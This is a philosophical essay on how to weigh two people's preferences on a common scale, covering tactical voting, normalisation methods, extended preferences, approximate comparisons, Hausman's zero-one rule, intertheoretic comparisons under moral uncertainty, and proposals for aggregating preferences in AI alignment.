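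Random dictatorship removes the incentive to lie. If a coin toss decides whether Ann or Ben chooses, neither can gain by misstating a favourite. But this gives each an expected utility of 0.5, whereas M would give each 0.55. *Lying in negotiations* describes this as a general trade-off in which rules that allow larger gains from trade are also easier to exploit. It suggests either accepting smaller gains or finding out what the other side really values. Another suggestion is to make people believe that a random dictator will decide, then use their honest reports to find the best compromise. That would stop working as soon as people learned about it.

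### Agents that vote tactically

Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments show how tactical voting can affect a compromise. Besides variance normalisation, they tested a system they call Nash voting, after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Each moral theory gets the same number of votes to cast for or against actions. The system multiplies these votes by the credence in that theory, and the action with the highest total wins. The researchers trained a separate agent for each theory to achieve as much as possible of what that theory values.

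In the simplest trolley problem, each theory put all its votes on its favourite action, and the theory with more credence won regardless of how many people were on the track. When a compromise was available, the agent almost never chose it, because the stronger side, like the six people who buried M, had no reason to accept less than its favourite. Adding the doomsday action made no difference because neither theory needed to use votes against it.

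The theories voted less ruthlessly when they had less information. When a second trolley problem with unknown stakes followed the first, they sometimes saved votes for it if few people were at risk in the first. When a theory's opponent could have one of several sets of preferences during training, the agent occasionally chose the compromise. These results fit the argument that variance normalisation rewards honesty only when voters are ignorant of each other, but training was unstable and the experiments involved only two theories at a time. We also can't infer from them how people would score real options, since people may lie less skilfully or care about honesty.

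Ecoffet and Lehman's own solution was to stop the theories from voting freely, since a program can calculate how good each action is according to a theory without relying on a report. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that a form of variance normalisation results if theories may choose only an affine transformation of their true values as their votes. Ann and Ben can't use this solution unless somebody can check what M is worth to each of them.

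## Whether a common scale is discovered or decided

Even if somebody could check every number that Ann and Ben report, so that neither could gain by lying, they would still need a value for r. If Ann says it is 0.5 and Ben says it is 2, one of them may be wrong about a fact, such as the height of a mountain. Or there may be no fact about r, in which case they are arguing about how much influence each should have.

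### Three aims a normalisation can have

*Statistical normalization methods* distinguishes three aims. Range normalisation, for example, could be:

- a description, on which everyone's best outcome really is equally good and everyone's worst equally bad
- a policy of counting people as if that were true, for the sake of fairness, even though some of them have more at stake
- a settlement that people can accept as fair when there is no truth about how they compare, which is one way to understand voting by scores

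Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't choose between these aims, because they only want to compare statistical methods. But critics of a method need to know its aim, because an objection that would refute the method as a description of a common scale may be irrelevant if the method is meant as a settlement.

Suppose Ben is a utility monster, to whom everything matters a hundred times as much as it does to Ann. Choosing M instead of B then raises Ann's utility by 0.55 and lowers Ben's by 45. An r of 1 is false as a description of how they compare, but it can still be defended as a policy, because its purpose was to limit the influence of appetites like Ben's. The objection to the policy is moral. If those 45 units are agony, why should fairness to Ann outweigh them? If there is no truth about how people compare, "a hundred times as much" means nothing, so the example can't even be stated.

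Other objections divide in the same way.

| Objection | To a description | To a policy | To a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap between A and B is trivial for Ann but means chronic pain for Ben | Shows that equal ranges are false | Demands a reason for ignoring the difference | Assumes a comparison that supposedly doesn't exist |
| Listing the same flat twice changes r | Fatal, since a longer list doesn't change what Ben gains | Makes the policy arbitrary | People can agree on a list first |
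| Ben can gain by lying | Irrelevant to which r is true | Makes the policy hard to apply | Serious, since the settlement depends on reports |

### Being this person in this situation

The case for discovery begins with how readily we compare people's well-being in ordinary life. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, take it as given that some of these comparisons are true. They give the example of Donald, who donates $5 so that a child in a malarial region gets a mosquito net. He donates because he believes, correctly, that he loses far less than the child can expect to gain.

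A sceptic can admit that we compare different people's well-being and still ask what makes those comparisons true. If well-being is pleasure, similarities between brains might make them true. If it consists of things like friendship and understanding, people's circumstances might. The question is harder to answer if well-being means getting what one prefers, because Ann's preferences and Ben's are separate rankings, and neither refers to the other.

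Harsanyi's answer was to use what philosophers call extended preferences. These rank alternatives that each specify a person, that person's tastes and their situation, such as being Ann, with Ann's tastes, under option A. Suppose an onlooker imagines having an even chance of being Ann or Ben. If she is indifferent between A and B, she treats the gap between the two options as equally large for both people, and r is 1. If she is indifferent only when her chance of being Ann is two-thirds, r is 2. Her preferences between such gambles provide the common scale that Ann's and Ben's own preferences lacked.

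Greaves and Lederman argue that Ann can sensibly prefer being Ben, even though she could not possibly be him, because her preference concerns properties, such as being Ben and living in B, and not an impossible world in which two people are one. We understand what it means to say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. John can have this preference without being able to act on it, just as a sick person can prefer to be well without being able to do anything about it.

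The more serious difficulty is that onlookers disagree. Harsanyi thought they would agree if we described the alternatives fully. One onlooker prefers a life of adventure with a taste for adventure, and another a quiet life with a taste for quiet, but something in their genes or upbringing caused this difference. If we include those causes in the description of each life, he argued, every onlooker will rank the lives alike.

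*Extended preferences* (Broome 1998) shows that this argument confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. In Broome's example, Olga values understanding more than money, and Neil values money more than understanding. Olga would rather be an academic who loves academic life than a banker who loves high pay. Adding "and whose upbringing produced a love of high pay" to the banker's description gives her no reason to change her mind, because her own upbringing still makes her value understanding more.

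If Ann's extended preferences put r at 0.8 and Ben's put it at 1.3, somebody has to combine the two, and we are back to aggregating preferences that conflict. Even if we could find a good way to do that, Greaves and Lederman argue, the approach would face a further problem. Suppose Ann and Ben each prefer fame to a quiet life for themselves, but everyone, including the two of them, would rather be quiet Ann than famous Ben, and rather be quiet Ben than famous Ann. If we respect each person's preferences about their own life and everyone's shared preferences about the rest, then:

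- famous Ann is better off than quiet Ann
- quiet Ann is better off than famous Ben
- famous Ben is better off than quiet Ben
- quiet Ben is better off than famous Ann

This is a circle, so it can't be right. Greaves and Lederman find all three ways out unattractive. One is to overrule what Ann and Ben want for themselves, which abandons the idea that well-being is getting what one prefers. Another is to say that one life is better than another only if no rational, informed person prefers the other. But then a single person in a country who thinks education is a curse would stop us from saying that an educated life is better than an otherwise identical uneducated one.

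Finally, we could insist that rational, fully informed people never disagree about which life is better. But if well-being depends on what rational people prefer, and being rational includes preferring the better life, the definition is circular. Greaves and Lederman compare it to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those who believe the truths of mathematics.

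This is a strong case against deriving r from preferences alone, but it doesn't count against r being a matter of fact, and neither Broome nor Greaves and Lederman think it does. Broome concludes that information about well-being must come from something besides preferences. Feelings and circumstances remain possible sources, but how precisely they can determine r is an open question.

### Comparisons that are real but approximate

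Amartya Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can answer this without knowing exactly how much Nero enjoyed the fire. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) builds a theory around comparisons like this one. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his are dying of haemorrhagic fever, Zara is better off on any account of well-being. If their circumstances are much alike, there may be no answer to the question of who is better off.

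Pivato describes each person by a mental state, which includes personality, memories and desires, and a physical state, which includes health and wealth. The model uses an incomplete ranking of these pairs of states, so some pairs cannot be compared with each other.

Pivato's most original argument for the model is that if we can compare ourselves with our past and future selves, we can plausibly compare ourselves with at least some other people. Someone who says "I enjoy playing the piano more now than I did as a teenager" is comparing two minds that may differ a great deal. So is anyone who saves money because they expect it to do more good later, or who decides whether to have therapy that will change what they want. One version of the model assumes that each person can judge accurately only among minds similar to their own. If these judgements are consistent, the model joins them into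 a ranking that covers everyone. We could then compare Ann with Ben through a series of people in between, although small errors might add up.

In Sen's model, approximate knowledge of the weights can be enough for a joint decision. The model treats the weights as unknown within limits and ranks one option above another only if its weighted sum is higher for all weights within those limits. If we know that r lies between 0.9 and 1.2, M wins. If we know only that r lies between 0.5 and 1.5, we can't rank A, M and B, but we can still rank A above X, because A scores 1 and X at most 0.75. Pareto dominance alone wouldn't give us this ranking, since Ben prefers X to A.

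Pivato notes that crude comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to take money from the extremely rich to help the destitute, or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague. Two friends choosing a flat may need a more precise comparison, because their stakes are probably close enough that the answer depends on where r falls within the range.

### Choosing a value openly

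Robbins regarded equal capacity for satisfaction as an ethical principle. He accepted that ethical judgements have an important place in economics, and he didn't conclude that economists should stop comparing people.

Karni and Weymark follow him in their proof that impartiality requires equal weights. They argue separately that strength of preference is meaningful, that differences on the scale from 0 to 1 can measure it, and that we can compare it between people. They don't claim that theirs is the only way to measure it. They also agree with Philippe Mongin that only a normative claim can establish which strengths of preference should matter to society. Their scale therefore expresses the ethical views of whoever makes the social judgement.

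Treating the scale as a decision is honest, since an r of 1 can look like a measurement when somebody has chosen it. It also means that no discovery about Ben's feelings can refute the scale, which is less clearly a merit. If the choice is trivial for Ann but means chronic pain for Ben, someone who still sets r at 1 is ignoring a relevant fact, unless they can explain why fairness requires them to set it aside. But if we know only that r is somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5, somebody has to choose a value, and treating both people alike is a sensible way to do it.

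### Hausman's argument about preference satisfaction

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, reaches the scale from 0 to 1 without appealing to fairness. He asks what follows if well-being is literally the satisfaction of preferences, so that it depends on how closely the world matches what a person prefers, regardless of how the person feels.

If we know only the order of someone's preferences, we can identify the top and the bottom, but everything else is just somewhere in between. Counting the alternatives above and below an outcome doesn't help, because how we divide up the alternatives is arbitrary, and there are infinitely many once we include lotteries. Lottery-based utilities give distances, but if they have no limits, the distance to the top is infinite for everybody. We can say how far up a person's scale an outcome lies only if the utilities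 have both an upper and a lower limit.

Hausman then argues that everyone's top must count as equal, and everyone's bottom too. If Ann and Ben are both at the bottom, neither has any preference satisfied, so neither can have less preference satisfaction than the other. Saying that Ben is even worse off appeals to something other than preference satisfaction, such as his misery. Hausman also supposes that Ben is at the top of his ranking and that his preferences change to match Ann's, while he stays at the top and is no better or worse off than before. If Ann's top were higher than Ben's old one, the change would have made him better off, which contradicts the supposition.

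On this view the utility monster can't exist. However greedy Ben is, his preferences can't be more than fully satisfied.

Hausman's scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, not just the options on a list. If the gap between A and B is a fifth of Ann's scale but a tenth of Ben's, r is 0.5 and A wins. Ben may have the longer scale only because he is better at imagining horrors or delights. People who are good at imagining bliss count as worse off than others in the same situation, and people who are good at imagining misery count as better off. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader complained that the rule would make a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as important as a human's. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally.

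Hausman accepts that these results are implausible and blames the theory that well-being is preference satisfaction. He argues that if taking this theory literally leads to an implausible rule, well-being must be something else.

Others reject the first step, Hausman's claim that the zero-one rule is the only one available. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note* (1996), argues that he fails to show this. She adds that if a theory of well-being had to yield morally acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories would fail as well. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that their other normalisations clearly refute Hausman's claim.

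It isn't so clear that they do. Under variance normalisation with our five options, moving from worst to best counts as 3.16 for Ben and 2.47 for Ann. If each has gone from complete dissatisfaction to complete satisfaction, Hausman could ask what Ben has gained more of. The other formulas show that we can put preferences on a common scale in other ways, but not that these scales measure satisfaction.

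The argument about change looks weaker because it assumes that Ben is no better off after his preferences change, as long as he stays at the top. Someone who thinks one person's top can be higher than another's would also say that Ben's top could be higher or lower after the change. Pivato similarly treats past and future selves as different people for this purpose. Hausman may be right that a bare ranking contains nothing that could make one top higher than another, but then the argument about change adds little.

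### Moral theories have no feelings

None of the evidence that might settle r for two people exists for two moral theories, because a theory has no brain to examine and no past self to remember. If a choice matters a hundred times more under total utilitarianism than under average utilitarianism, nobody experiences the difference.

The utility monster also looks different when we compare theories rather than people, because discounting a theory wrongs nobody, whereas counting only a hundredth of what Ben has at stake might wrong him. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore need a reason other than fairness for giving theories equal say. They suggest neutrality, meaning that a rule for handling uncertainty shouldn't generally recommend acts that are very bad according to a theory the person is very confident in, whichever theory that is. This is a reason about how an uncertain person should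 act, so it can support a policy or a settlement without showing how the theories really compare.

Carr's *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* divides the difficulty into two problems. The one Carr calls easy arises when both theories have meaningful differences in value but no shared unit. If only happiness matters according to one theory and only virtue according to the other, neither theory gives an exchange rate between happiness and virtue, and averaging their numbers is like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

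Carr is fairly optimistic about this problem because several solutions exist, though all face objections. The philosopher William MacAskill has compared choice-worthiness to electric charge. We can measure charge in coulombs or faradays, but one object really does have more of it than another. Likewise, one theory might really give a choice more importance than another theory does. This would make r a fact, but nobody has an instrument for measuring choice-worthiness as physicists do for charge. Carr prefers to avoid separate theories and consider how choice-worthy an act might really be, whatever the true theory is. The agent must then assign probabilities to different degrees of choice-worthiness, and it's hard to see how to do that without already having a scale.

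The hard problem arises when a theory only ranks options. Carr doubts that such theories are credible. If someone could donate $5,000 to a malaria charity, donate $4,999, or bomb a school, a theory of this kind would rank the bombing last but wouldn't imply that it is much worse than the other two. More plausibly, a theory supplies some information about the sizes of gaps but not exact numbers. Carr represents such a theory by a set of value functions, much as we give Chile's latitude as a range. This lets us reason about vague theories without inventing precise values. If a theory really does only rank options, the available decision rules would generally rule out only dominated ones, which for Ann and Ben are X and Y.

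Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, objects to setting any fixed exchange rate. Suppose an AI system allocates medical resources to promote both total and average well-being. Eckersley argues that a linear exchange rate between a total and an average makes no conceptual sense, and that one will easily swamp the other. If we multiply the average by eight billion before adding it to the total, the two count equally in a world of eight billion people, but in a world of eight trillion the total counts a thousand times as much as the average.

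The example is a good warning against rates that seem sensible only in familiar conditions. The rate does still make sense, because it specifies the population at which the two goals count equally. But neither goal determines what that population should be, so somebody has to choose it.

Eckersley would rather give the system uncertain objectives, so that it could treat some outcomes as incomparable or be only 70% sure that one is better. It could then ask a person, choose at random or do nothing, though Eckersley admits none of these is ideal.

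### Whether AI systems should aggregate preferences at all

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that satisfying everyone's combined preferences is the wrong aim for AI systems that serve many people. One reason is that the answers developers collect may not measure what we care about. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers would measure their enjoyment, but not whether the model should reproduce the stories, and we might want to give copyright holders a veto. Another reason is that any comparison between people needs a moral justification, which utility theory can't supply.

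The other reasons are practical. No computer could work out the best outcome for all of humanity, no developer has the incentive to build an impartial system, and anyone who did build one would hold enormous power. These reasons would apply even if we knew r exactly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people negotiate standards for each kind of system, as they do for other social roles. For instance, an assistant should avoid harming third parties, and a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. These standards would be based on fair agreement, which might mean that everyone gains from a fair starting point, or that nobody could reasonably reject the result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on such standards more easily than on a single measure for ranking every consequence.

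That seems right, partly because people can accept a standard for different reasons. If Ann thinks r is 0.9 and Ben thinks it is 1.2, both can agree to a rule that selects M.

But the proposal still requires comparisons of strength. To decide whether Ben can reasonably reject a rule, we have to ask whether it burdens him more than the alternative would burden Ann. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make such a comparison when they say that one person's wish to avoid severe illness should count for more than another's wish to avoid the inconvenience of a mask. They also suggest that, when people disagree strongly about what is harmful, a system might give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly, which requires comparing the strength of people's objections.

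Comparing illness with wearing a mask needs only the rough knowledge that Pivato describes, but rules about smaller burdens will need more. If Ann says she can't sleep in B and Ben says he can't work in A, they can't tell whose objection is more reasonable without comparing how much each would lose.
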